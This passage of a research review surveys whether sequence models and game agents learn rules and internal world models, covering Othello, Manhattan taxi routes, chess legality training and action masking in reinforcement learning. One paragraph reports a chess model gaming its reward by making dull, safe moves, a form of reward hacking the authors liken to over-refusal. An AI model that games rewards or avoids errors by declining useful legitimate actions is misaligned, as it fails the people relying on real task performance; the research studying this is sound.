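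In chess, the link between the internal board and the choice of move seems weaker. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their models with an auxiliary loss for predicting the board with a linear probe. For the model trained on 16 million human games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 97% to nearly 100%, while the share of legal moves stayed at about 99.8%. The gradients of the two losses at the last layer were almost at right angles, so changing the activations to improve one prediction barely affected the other. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extra training has a negligible effect and that the board recovered by their probes does not causally affect most of the models' choices.

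The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete, because their probes read only the last layer, where the choice of move is already mostly fixed. Li and colleagues found that edits to Othello-GPT's last layers also had little effect, but edits that began in the middle layers worked. The extra training also seems to have helped in unfamiliar positions. After 30 random moves by each player, the model trained without it failed in 49.5% of games against a random opponent, compared with 34.3% for the model trained with it. Against the strongest opponent, the failure rate fell from 86.4% to 79.7%. These results come from one pair of models, and the extra labels described the state of the board rather than which moves were legal, but they show that an auxiliary loss can reduce failures in unfamiliar positions without changing the legality rate in ordinary ones.

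### One rule or many local ones

Even if Othello-GPT uses an internal board, it may not apply one general procedure to it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found many separate decision rules, each covering a small part of the board, though they could not exclude a single compact algorithm alongside them. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes rules that each cover one square, one direction and one number of discs to flip. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) approximated individual neurons' behaviour with decision trees based on the board's contents, and found neurons that respond to particular patterns of trapped discs.

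A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues argued that such a collection of local rules may be close to the best a network of this design can do, since it has only eight layers to check every square and direction. The local rules give the same answers as the general rule as long as they cover every case. If they leave out rare patterns, the network will make illegal moves when those patterns occur, and a test on ordinary games may contain too few of them to reveal the errors.

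Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what Othello models had learned by giving them new tasks. They randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained a model further on a small sample, and looked at its predictions for other games. A model that organised games by their boards should give the same prediction for two games that reach the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello was no better at this than one starting from scratch, and it was worse at separating games that reached different boards. It was especially likely to give the same prediction for different boards if they had the same legal moves. When they trained a model to reconstruct boards, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They describe this as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate what is legal.

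That may be enough for an agent that only has to choose a permitted next action. It causes problems later, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves after the next turn.

Researchers disagree about how to describe what these models have learned. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that Othello-GPT has a systematic understanding of the game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and argue that all of them learned the layout of the board. The evidence best fits the middle position taken in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), that the network has an internal model of the board but this model explains only part of its behaviour.

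In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on mixtures of Othello variants, including one in which a move is legal whenever it touches one of the player's own discs. They found that probes for the board in one variant could steer the model's play in another. A model can evidently use the same representation of the board under different rules, so finding that representation does not show which rule the model will apply.

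### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them, written as compass directions. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and then the turns. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and a turn was valid if a street left the current intersection in that direction.

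They trained three transformers, one on shortest paths, one on shortest paths with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and one on random walks. All three did very well by the usual measures. Their most probable next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes between new pairs of points were valid. Linear probes could also read the current intersection from the activations in 91% to 99% of cases.

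Vafa and colleagues argue that checking whether a model's next step is valid is too easy a test. In a small version of one of their examples, a rack has two columns, left (L) and right (R), each with room for three discs, and players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. The sequences LR and RL both leave one disc in each column, so the same continuations are legal after both. The sequence LL leads to a different state, but both columns are still open, so the next legal moves are the same as after LR. The difference appears only two moves later, because two more discs fit in the left column after LR but not after LL.

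The first test, compression, checks that the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The second test, distinction, uses two sequences that lead to different states. It finds the shortest continuations that are legal after the first sequence but not after the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after the first and rejects after the second. For LR and LL there are six such continuations: LL, LRL, RLL, LRRL, RLRL and RRLL. A model that always gives L and R equal probability has learned nothing about the rack. It passes the compression test because it treats all sequences alike, but its distinction recall is zero. With seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, such a model would still give only valid moves in more than 99% of states.

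A real model gives every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave each of its steps a probability above 1%. This threshold puts models trained on efficient routes at a disadvantage in the distinction test, because they may give a legal turn a low probability if it leads away from the destination.

### What detours revealed

Forced detours avoid this problem because the model only has to choose valid turns from wherever it ends up. At each step, with a fixed probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's turn with a random valid one that still left a route to the destination. They ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. The last four columns show the share of routes or games that were valid throughout.

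| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest taxi routes | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Taxi routes with altered street lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random taxi routes | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Championship Othello games | 0% | 27% | 100% | 66% | 5% | 1% |
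| Random Othello games | 98% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 99% |

All the training routes had fewer than 100 turns, so a 1% detour rate means less than one detour per route on average. That rate still made about 30% of routes fail for the model trained on shortest paths, which suggests that a single detour was often enough to cause a failure. Not all of these failures involved a turn into a nonexistent street, because a route that stopped short of its destination also counted as invalid. Even for the model trained on random routes, only 74% of routes were valid at a detour rate of 75%.

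The championship version of Othello-GPT also produced only valid games without detours, even though its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time on games between human experts. When generating its own moves, it probably kept to sequences it had learned well.

The taxi results also help show whether random data works better because it covers more or because there is more of it. The random dataset was again the largest, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million shortest paths. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on 31 million routes with altered street lengths, and it handled detours no better than the shortest-path model despite using a much larger network. Detour handling evidently improved with data that included every sort of legal turn, but not with more goal-directed data.

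Vafa and colleagues also drew a street map from each model's routes. Their algorithm started with Manhattan's intersections and added real streets wherever a route followed them. It invented a street only when a route could not otherwise continue. The map for the model trained on random routes included streets that pointed in impossible directions and would have had to pass over other streets. The researchers then took a set of correct routes and added random errors to as many as the model had got wrong. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were worse than occasional slips. The model's map summarizes its output and doesn't show that the network contains such a map.

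### Longer training and extra objectives

Some of these failures came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained new models on the random taxi routes for six passes through the data, whereas Vafa and colleagues had used one. At a detour rate of 75%, an ordinary transformer produced valid routes 85% of the time and had a compression score of 65%.

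Teoh and colleagues also tried auxiliary losses. Their own method trains a small additional network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the turn taken, then discards that network after training. The method raised the compression score to 71% and the share of valid routes under detours to 95%. Every model they compared had a perfect next-turn score on familiar routes, so that score could not have shown the improvement.

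Better compression doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. A model trained to predict several turns ahead also produced 95% valid routes under detours, with a compression score of 64%. Another multi-turn method scored only 32% for compression, but 87% of its routes under detours were valid, slightly more than for the ordinary transformer.

An auxiliary loss can also teach a network illegal steps. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a tiny model that learns two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When trained to predict only the next stop, the model learned only the steps in the data. When also trained to predict the stop after next, it strengthened the step from A to D, which never appears in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so the loss for predicting E from A rewarded a move to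 either. Zhong and colleagues reduced such steps in larger models by adding another loss that keeps each predicted internal state close to the one the network actually reaches at that step.

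## Chess models given extra training on legal moves

Mészáros and colleagues found that a network can learn to move legally in nearly all ordinary chess positions by copying Stockfish's best moves. Extra training on legality can therefore help more when demonstrations are scarce or when the model starts out knowing little about chess. Researchers have tried several forms of this training, but they have not always counted the models' illegal moves.

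### Labels for the type of piece

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on up to 200,000 recorded games. They wrote each move as a start square and an end square, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 became "f1b5". This notation leaves out the type of piece. To predict a legal end square, a model has to work out from the earlier moves that f1 holds a bishop.

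For some models, the researchers inserted a letter naming the piece before a random 15% or 25% of the training moves. The model had to predict these letters like the rest of the text, so predicting them served as a kind of auxiliary loss. The letters described the board and did not mark moves as legal or illegal, so they were not permission labels, but a piece's type largely determines where it may go. The test games contained no such letters.

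Toshniwal and colleagues measured legality directly by giving each model 1,000 unfinished games, each with the start square of the next move, and checking whether the model's most probable end square completed a legal move. In each table cell, the first number is for the model trained without letters and the second is for the model trained with them. The last three columns count illegal moves by cause.

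| Training games | Legal moves | Impossible for that type of piece | Path blocked | Own king left in check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15,000 | 74.0% → 88.4% | 168 → 20 | 48 → 58 | 40 → 38 |
| 50,000 | 92.9% → 94.9% | 16 → 3 | 30 → 30 | 25 → 18 |
| 200,000 | 97.7% → 97.0% | 1 → 0 | 10 → 19 | 12 → 11 |

With 15,000 games, the letters cut illegal moves by more than half. Nearly all of the reduction was in moves the piece could never make, such as a bishop moving like a rook. The letters did not help the model avoid moves blocked by other pieces. Blocked moves became slightly more common, but only because the model predicted more moves that suited the piece, and some of those were blocked. Among the predictions that suited the piece, 5.8% had a blocked path without the letters and 5.9% with them.

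In another version, the researchers put the correct letter before every move in both training and testing. Trained on 15,000 games, this model mistook the type of piece only once but tried to move through other pieces 99 times.

Training on more games reduced mistakes about piece types, as the letters did. Without letters, these mistakes fell from 168 with 15,000 games to 16 with 50,000 and one with 200,000. The second model made seven more illegal moves at 200,000 games, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The remaining errors depended on several pieces at once. When the king was in check and another piece had to move, the model trained on 200,000 games without letters made an illegal move in 7 of 26 cases. When there was no check and the moving piece was not the king, it made no errors of this kind in 835 cases.

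Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found a similarly narrow effect with demonstrations alone. They trained a small chess model on games in which no check ever occurs, then trained it further on 3,072 replies to knight checks. Knights jump over other pieces, so a player can't block such a check and has to move the king or capture the knight. The model's total probability on legal moves rose from 0.57 to 0.90 in new positions with a knight check. In positions where the only legal reply is to block, it fell from 0.39 to 0.35. Training on examples of blocks raised it to 0.89. Both kinds of reply follow from the rule that players may not leave their king in check, but training on replies to knight checks did not help the model block. Permission labels may likewise need to cover each kind of case.

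### Masks and penalties during training

The piece letters conveyed a fact that a player needs to apply the rules. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) used crude labels for permission itself. The model, CHSM8, is a transformer that imitates human players on Lichess. It has separate softmax outputs for the start square, the end square, the type of piece and the piece a pawn promotes to. The labels ruled out start squares that don't hold one of the player's own pieces, end squares that do, and types of piece no longer on the board.

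Badanin compared three treatments in 30-minute training runs. One ignored the labels, another used them as an action mask during training, and the third left all moves available but penalized the model for putting probability on forbidden ones. The table gives the validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts human moves in games it has not seen. Badanin always computed it without a mask. The two rounds used different networks, so only losses in the same column are comparable.

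| Treatment | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No legality training | 3.3389 | – |
| Mask during training | 6.4273 | – |
| Penalty with weight 0.1 | 3.3379 | – |
| Penalty with weight 0.5 | 3.3352 | 3.3038 |
| Penalty with weight 1 | – | 3.3128 |
| Penalty with weight 2 | – | 3.3258 |
| Penalty with weight 4 | – | 3.3333 |

The masked model did so badly because the network never learned to lower the logits of masked options, which receive no gradient, as in the ten-action example.

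The size of the gap suggests how much probability the masked model put on legal moves once the mask was removed. If a model puts a total probability M on legal moves without a mask, masking divides each legal move's probability by M, so removing the mask raises the loss by −ln M. The masked model's loss was 3.09 higher than that of the model with no legality training. If the two models predicted moves about equally well with the mask in place, M was typically around e^−3.09, or 5%.

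A network that spread its probability evenly over the squares would do better than that. At the start of a game, 16 of the 64 squares hold one of the player's pieces and 48 do not, so M would be 16/64 × 48/64, or about 19%. The masked network probably learned to favour e2 as a start square from the many positions in which a pawn stands there, and was not trained to stop doing so once the pawn had left.

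The masked model could still play well. In actual games, a chess program supplies CHSM8 with the legal moves and the model only ranks them, so the scores it gives illegal moves don't affect its play. A loss computed with the mask would have been a better guide to how well it plays, but the unmasked loss is more relevant to rule-following.

Unlike the loss of a separate permission classifier, the penalty acts on the policy's own probabilities, so its gradient reaches the policy's logits directly. In the simplest version, the penalty is λ·m, where m is the total probability on forbidden actions. Its gradient on the logit of an action with probability p is λ·p·(1 − m) if the action is forbidden and −λ·p·m if it is allowed. In the ten-action example, every p is 0.1 and m is 0.6. Adding the penalty to the behaviour-cloning loss gives these gradients:

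| Action | No penalty | Weight 0.5 | Weight 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's choice (1, allowed) | −0.90 | −0.93 | −1.14 |
| Other allowed actions (3) | +0.10 | +0.07 | −0.14 |
| Forbidden actions (6) | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.26 |

With a weight of 0.5, training lowers the probability of the forbidden actions faster than that of the three allowed actions the expert didn't choose, which cloning alone does not do. With a weight of 4, training makes those three allowed actions more likely.

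A likely reason larger weights hurt CHSM8, though Badanin did not test it, is that the penalty treats all legal moves as equally good. A heavy penalty therefore pulls the network towards legal moves in general and away from learning which of them people play. In the long run the two losses should agree, because the human players in the data never move illegally and a perfect imitator of them would incur no penalty. But a network trained for only half an hour is still far from a perfect imitator.

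The penalty helped very little, if at all. At a weight of 0.5, the loss fell by 0.0037, which means the typical probability of the human's move rose by about 0.4%. With one run per setting, that could be chance. The steady rise in loss in the second round is less likely to be chance, but that round had no run without a penalty, so even a weight of 4 may have been better than no penalty.

The labels also covered only a small part of the rules. At the start of a game, moving a rook from a1 to a5 passes all three checks, because a1 holds one of the player's pieces, a5 is empty and there are rooks on the board. But the move is illegal because a pawn is in the way. Because the outputs are separate, the network also can't directly tie an end square to a particular start square.

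Above all, Badanin measured how well the models predicted human moves and how strongly they played, and did not measure legality.

### Legal moves as an extra task for language models

Language models can learn about legality through ordinary questions and answers. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 on 100,000 chess positions, each paired with the best move according to Stockfish. Other copies also trained on 200,000 examples that asked them either to name a legal move or to write out the position after a given move.

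Each example included written reasoning. For the legal-move task, the reasoning listed the player's pieces, traced one piece to the squares it could reach, and ended with a choice of one of those squares. The researchers added positions with checks, pins and other special cases. They gave the losses for the extra tasks the same weight as the loss for the main task.

Kim and colleagues wrote the positions either in FEN, a compact notation that represents each row of the board with a few letters and digits, or as a text diagram that shows all 64 squares in a grid. The table gives the share of 5,000 new positions in which a model found Stockfish's best move, averaged over three training runs.

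| Model | Format in training | Format in testing | Best moves only | With the extra tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Diagram | Diagram | 20.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | FEN | FEN | 19.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Diagram | FEN | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | FEN | Diagram | 16.1% | 16.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Diagram | Diagram | 17.6% | 19.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | FEN | FEN | 17.2% | 18.5% |
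| Olmo 3 7B | Diagram | FEN | 15.7% | 18.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | FEN | Diagram | 15.2% | 7.7% |

The extra tasks tripled the number of training examples, so the models might have improved simply because they trained more. Kim and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-14B on 300,000 best-move examples instead. It reached 22.2% on diagrams, almost the same as the 22.6% with the extra tasks. The extra tasks are therefore about as useful as more best-move examples, but they are much easier to produce because a short program can generate them without a strong chess engine.

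The researchers also tried 200,000 examples of less relevant tasks, such as reversing a row of the board or counting the pieces. These helped less and not as consistently, which suggests that the content of the extra tasks mattered. Training on legal moves alone gave a modest gain, as did training on next positions alone, and the two together worked best, so learning which moves are legal can't account for the full two-point gain.

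Changing the format of the position is a mild out-of-distribution test, since only the way the position is written changes. The extra tasks improved accuracy in most of these tests, but halved it for the Olmo model that was trained on FEN and tested on diagrams. Qwen3-14B had no similar drop, and the smaller Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 15.3%. Whatever the cause of Olmo's drop, extra training on rules in one format can make a model worse at the same game in another.

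All these figures measure move quality, and the comparison does not include how often the models made illegal moves. When a model finds the best move in 22.6% of positions, its other moves could be anything from second-best to illegal. The gain could come from fewer illegal moves, better choices among legal ones, or both.

A chess model's ability to make legal moves can change independently of its ability to find the best ones. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a chess language model made legal moves 38% of the time after imitation training. Versions that also had reinforcement learning reached 52% and 61%, depending on how they reasoned. All versions found Stockfish's top move in 9–10% of positions, so a test of best moves alone would have missed the improvement in legality.

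Kim and colleagues looked at illegal moves in a different task, where Qwen3-8B wrote comments on chess moves. They used another language model, equipped with chess software, to check the claims in its comments on 50 test examples. Training first on best moves and the extra tasks, all with diagrams, raised the share of correct claims from 44% to 51%. Yet the comments contained illegal sequences of moves more often than those of the original, untrained model. Kim and colleagues point out that the trained model also described longer continuations, which gave it more chances to make mistakes. Counting illegal moves per move mentioned would show whether the model had become less reliable or was only mentioning more moves.

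Another of their experiments shows that skills learned as separate text tasks can combine poorly. They trained Qwen3-8B to convert FEN into a diagram, to update a diagram after a move and to convert a diagram back into FEN. When it had to do all three in a row, it got the right position only 0.3% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a model trained on the whole sequence. A model that has learned to answer questions about legality may likewise fail to use that knowledge when choosing a move.

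### Answering questions about the rules and following them

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) measured move legality, move quality and knowledge of the rules in the same models. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model. When asked for the best move in each of 400 positions, without a list of options, it gave a legal move only 8% of the time.

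The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of data, each with about 15 million tokens. One mixture contained automatically generated questions about the board. Some asked whether a given move was legal, so their answers are permission labels in text form. Others asked how many legal moves a piece had, whether the king was in check or which side had more material. Other mixtures contained Stockfish's best moves, or "best lines", which are sequences of four to six best moves for both sides.

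Every model then went through reinforcement learning on about 8,000 prompts. In most runs, the prompts covered four tasks: choosing a move, picking the best of five listed moves, picking the worst of five, and listing all the legal moves of one piece. The table shows the results on the 400 positions and each model's final score on 1,000 new board questions. Move quality is the average rank of the model's legal moves, from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best. "Trivial" moves are ones like pushing a pawn at the edge of the board or shuffling a rook back and forth.

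| Main training data | Legal after fine-tuning | Legal after reinforcement learning | Move quality | Trivial moves | Score on board questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A larger model's answers | 37% | 73% | 0.60 | 48% | 32.2% |
| Board questions | 44% | 72% | 0.54 | 40% | 58.0% |
| Best moves | 44% | 93% | 0.71 | 31% | 34.0% |
| Best lines | 48% | 85% | 0.63 | 64% | 37.2% |
| Best moves plus other data | 60% | 90% | 0.71 | 14% | 36.8% |
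| Best lines plus other data | 51% | 89% | 0.64 | 32% | 57.9% |

After fine-tuning, the model trained on board questions and the model trained on best moves made legal moves equally often. After reinforcement learning, 93% of the best-move model's moves were legal, compared with 72% for the board-question model. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is much too large to be explained by which 400 positions the researchers chose.

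The best-move model, however, scored only 34.0% on questions about the board, barely above the original Qwen model's 31.6%. The model trained on such questions scored 58.0% but was worse at making legal moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that choosing a strong move already requires much of what the board questions teach, so training on best moves covers both.

The board-question score is an imperfect measure of what a model knows. For example, the model trained on best moves plus other data scored zero on two of the five types of question because it did not follow the instructions. The best-move model was better than the board-question model at listing all the legal moves of one piece. The overlap between its list and the correct one was 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for the board-question model.

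The experiment may also not have tested the permission labels fairly, because a model can't gain much from labels it has only partly learned. In a side experiment, Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a much smaller model on the board questions. It learned to predict the right answer with near certainty for 97% of the answer text about material but only 25% of the answers about whether a move was legal, the lowest figure for any type of question. Answers about legality also made up only about 14% of the answer text.

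Adding several other kinds of data to the best moves, including the board questions, raised the share of legal moves after fine-tuning from 44% to 60%. The advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning, when the model with the added data made legal moves 90% of the time and the one without it 93%. Similarly, the piece letters in Toshniwal and colleagues' experiment helped a great deal at first but hardly at all once the models had more training on the moves themselves. The added data did have a lasting effect on the share of trivial moves, which was 14% with it and 31% without it.

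That share matters because a model can avoid illegal moves by making dull ones. Pushing a pawn at the edge of the board is usually legal and requires little attention to the other pieces. Dionisopoulos and colleagues treat the growth in such moves as reward hacking, meaning that the model earned reward without learning what the reward was meant to teach. This is the chess equivalent of over-refusal, because the model avoids breaking the rules by passing up many good legal moves.

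None of the runs cleanly isolates the effect of training on which moves are legal. Most of them, including the one trained on best moves, had to list legal moves during reinforcement learning. The closest comparison without this task is a model trained only to choose moves, first on a larger model's answers and then with reinforcement learning. It made legal moves 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on all four tasks with answers from the same source. But 55% of its moves were trivial, and their average quality was only 0.52. It also trained on about four times as many prompts for choosing a move during reinforcement learning, which alone could explain why more of its moves were legal.

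In larger runs, the two abilities improved together. The researchers trained one model on 60 million tokens of the best-move mixture, then 60 million of the best-line mixture, both of which included some board questions. After reinforcement learning, 98% of its moves were legal, its average move quality was 0.83, and it scored 82.3% on the board questions. The researchers did not do a run of the same size without those questions, so the questions' contribution is unknown.

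Dionisopoulos and colleagues also tested their models on some of the strange boards that Mészáros and colleagues had designed, including the ones crowded with knights and rooks. The task was to find a checkmate, and even the strongest model succeeded only 14.8% of the time. A legal move that misses the checkmate scores the same as an illegal move, so this result doesn't show whether any of the training makes a model follow the rules on boards unlike those it has seen.

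## Game agents that learn which actions are possible

Most of the chess models learned from moves that were always legal. An agent that learns a game by reinforcement learning has no such examples and must learn by trying which actions work. In games with many commands, most attempts fail. For example, the agent tries to open a door where there is none, or to move a unit from an empty square, and loses its turn. The game software can label impossible actions exactly, so researchers can compare agents that learn from reward alone with agents that have an action mask, which blocks those actions, and agents that also train on the labels.

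### Removing the mask after training

Huang and Ontañón used a strategy game that gives a simple measure of what an agent has learned while training with a mask. A worker earns one point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. The return is the total reward in one game, which lasts at most 200 steps. On each step, the agent chooses a map square and an order for the unit there. The mask removed invalid attack targets and squares without an available unit, but it did not check the rest of the order. Huang and Ontañón tested the trained agents both with the mask and without it.

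| Map | Return with the mask | Return without it | Invalid unit choices per game without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 81 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 137 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 166 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 151 |

On the largest map, at least three quarters of the choices made without the mask were invalid. That was still better than the 99.7% expected from random choices, so the policy had learned something about its units' locations from the rewards for valid choices. But it had no training on the squares that the mask removed, and Badanin's mask-trained chess model had the same weakness. The agents could still earn points because an invalid choice wasted only one step.

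Agents trained with penalties instead of a mask had the opposite problem. Huang and Ontañón tried three penalty sizes on each of the three larger maps. In eight of the nine cases, the agents almost never made an invalid unit choice, and their violation rates were among the lowest in the study. Yet none of them had a return above 1. They had learned from reward alone to select their own units, but not to do anything useful with them.

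Huang and Ontañón also tried a variant that used the mask when choosing an action but ignored it when computing the gradient. A rewarded choice then also lowers the logits of the invalid options, so the policy gets some information about them. On the smallest map, this agent's return reached 59.6 because it learned to cross the map for more resources. On the largest map, it needed 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for ordinary masking, and its policy changed much more with each update. Huang and Ontañón did not test this variant with the mask removed, so it is unclear whether the extra information would have reduced its invalid choices.

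### How learning from reward can suppress a valid action

In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues explain why agents that train without a mask can do badly when an essential action is rarely valid. In their example, an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor but is the only way forward on the staircase.

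The agents learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO scales each update by the action's advantage, A(s,a), which is the future reward expected after taking action a in state s minus the average expected in that state. An action with a reward of zero therefore usually produces a gradient, unlike in the simplest method, described in the first section. For example, trying to descend in the corridor brings no penalty, but walking towards the staircase would have been better, so "descend" has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely.

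The policy computes each logit as z_a(s) = w_a·h(s), where h(s) is the encoder's list of features for state s and w_a is the list of weights for action a. On average, a training update changes the weights for "descend" by

Δw_a = −η·E[c(s)·h(s)], with c(s) = π(a|s)·|A(s,a)|

Here η is the learning rate and E is the average over the states the agent visits, which so far are all in the corridor. A corridor state has more influence if the agent often tries to descend there, or if trying to descend makes it miss a better opportunity.

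The policy has only one set of weights for "descend", so the update also affects the staircase state, s*, which the agent has never reached. The logit there changes by

Δz_a(s*) = −η·h(s*)·E[c(s)·h(s)] = −κ

Let K be the sum of κ over all updates before the agent first reaches the staircase, and suppose that all n actions start with a probability of 1/n. The changes to the logits in any one state add up to zero, so the sum of exponentials in the softmax can't fall below its starting value. Therefore

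π(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K)/n

The theorem requires two conditions to hold until the agent first visits the staircase. First, the action must be invalid in every visited state and worth less there than the best valid action, which makes its advantage negative. Second, the features of the staircase must overlap with the weighted average of the features of visited states, which makes κ positive.

For example, suppose the encoder has two features, one for being underground and one for standing on a staircase. The corridor is then (1, 0) and the staircase is (1, 1). If an update lowers the first weight for "descend" by 0.1, the logit falls by 0.1 in both places. With 43 actions, "descend" starts with a probability of 1/43, or 0.023, and after 55 such updates its probability on the staircase is below 0.0001. If the encoder represented the staircase as (0, 1) instead, the same updates would have no effect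 there.

Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decay as exponential in the number of training steps, but the bound guarantees this only if κ stays above some fixed value. κ depends on the probability that the agent tries the action in the corridor, and that probability shrinks during training. In the simplest case, with one visited state, fixed action values and plain gradient steps, the probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, which is much slower than exponential decay. The theorem therefore establishes the direction of the effect but not its speed, which has to be measured.

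A common remedy for neglected actions is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy's probabilities spread out. The first version of the paper derives a minimum probability from this bonus, exp(−r_max/(β(1−γ))), where r_max is the largest reward, β is the weight of the bonus, and a reward's value is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. But with the settings for the paper's largest network, β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999, the minimum is e^(−500,000) even for a largest reward of 1, which is too small to protect any action. The abstract of the journal version instead calls the bonus "reactive rather than preventive", because it opposes the suppression only after the agent has visited the state and the probability has become small.

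### The staircase in Craftax

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the explanation mainly in Craftax, a survival game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in *Craftax* (2024). The agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and explores a series of underground floors. It has 43 actions, of which five to eight are typically valid at any moment. It earns 1, 3, 5 or 8 points the first time it completes each achievement in a game, depending on the achievement's difficulty. The other two test environments were Craftax-Classic, a smaller version with 17 actions, and a MiniHack task with 11 actions, in which the agent must cross five rooms to reach a staircase.

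Hand-written code assigned the permission labels by reading the exact state of the game. "Descend", for example, is valid only if the agent is standing on a ladder down and has killed at least eight monsters on the current floor. Most invalid actions do nothing. A few of the labels, however, rule out actions that are possible but dangerous, such as walking into lava, which ends the game in Craftax-Classic.

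In agents trained on Craftax without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, about 5% of the training. The largest network had been updated about 12,000 times by then, so an average fall in the logit of less than 0.0005 per update would have been enough to cause this drop. The probability stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps and recovered only once the agents were reaching staircases often. In MiniHack, the probability of opening a door when there was one to open fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Agents with a mask gave both actions a probability of roughly 0.5 to 1 when they were valid.

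Another possible explanation is that the agents avoided descending because it was dangerous. *Craftax* reports that in early experiments, when every achievement was worth one point, agents usually died soon after descending and learned to avoid it. Danger can't be the whole explanation, though, because the masked agents faced the same monsters and rewards and still descended.

The measurements are not an exact test of the theorem. The theorem covers only the period before the agent reaches any state where the action is valid, but the researchers could record the probability of "descend" on a staircase only if some agents reached one.

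Early in training, the agents without a mask chose a valid action on fewer than 15% of steps. On average, 12–19% of the actions are valid, so the agents did about as well as if they had chosen at random.

### Training the encoder on permission labels

A mask prevents the suppression because invalid actions no longer receive a gradient. But it also leaves the encoder with little training signal for distinguishing states where an action is valid from states where it isn't. Zabounidis and colleagues measured this by correlating the encoder's features in the two kinds of state. With the mask, the correlation stayed at about 0.8 or higher.

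They then added a permission classifier to the shared encoder and weighted its loss by λ = 10 in the main experiments. The mask stayed in place during training, so the policy learned to choose among valid actions while the classifier learned to predict which actions were valid.

They compared two ways of weighting the classifier's errors. The first, focal loss, gives less weight to outputs that are already nearly right. An output has a weight of 0.01 if the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 0.25 if the probability is 0.5. This helps when most labels are easy, but it treats an error about an action the agent would never choose the same as an error about the action it needs.

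The second method also weights each error by its effect on the policy. It compares the policy's probabilities under the true mask, π_true, with those under the mask that the classifier would produce, π_pred:

weight of action a = π(a|s)·|ln π_true(a|s) − ln π_pred(a|s)|

Suppose the policy gives "descend" a probability of 0.8 and drinking a potion a probability of 0.01. Wrongly ruling out "descend" then has roughly 80 times the weight of wrongly ruling out the potion. The researchers lowered the logits of invalid actions by a finite amount, since a probability of exactly zero would make the weight infinite. But the classifier gets little training on actions the policy currently ignores, so its predictions about them may be poor if the policy later changes.

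With this weighting, the feature correlation fell to about 0.4, which weakens but does not remove the overlap that suppression depends on. The fall was much smaller at first. For "descend" in the first 200 million steps, the correlation was 0.65–0.7 with the classifier and 0.75–0.85 without it. Agents trained with neither a mask nor a classifier eventually reached about 0.3 for "descend", so an encoder can learn to separate these states without permission labels. Zabounidis and colleagues consider this a by-product of the policy suppressing the action, because nothing had trained the encoder to predict validity.

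### Returns with true and learned masks

After training, the classifier can replace the true mask by blocking every action whose predicted chance of being valid is below 50%. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest this for robots trained in simulation, where software can supply exact labels that are unavailable in the real world.

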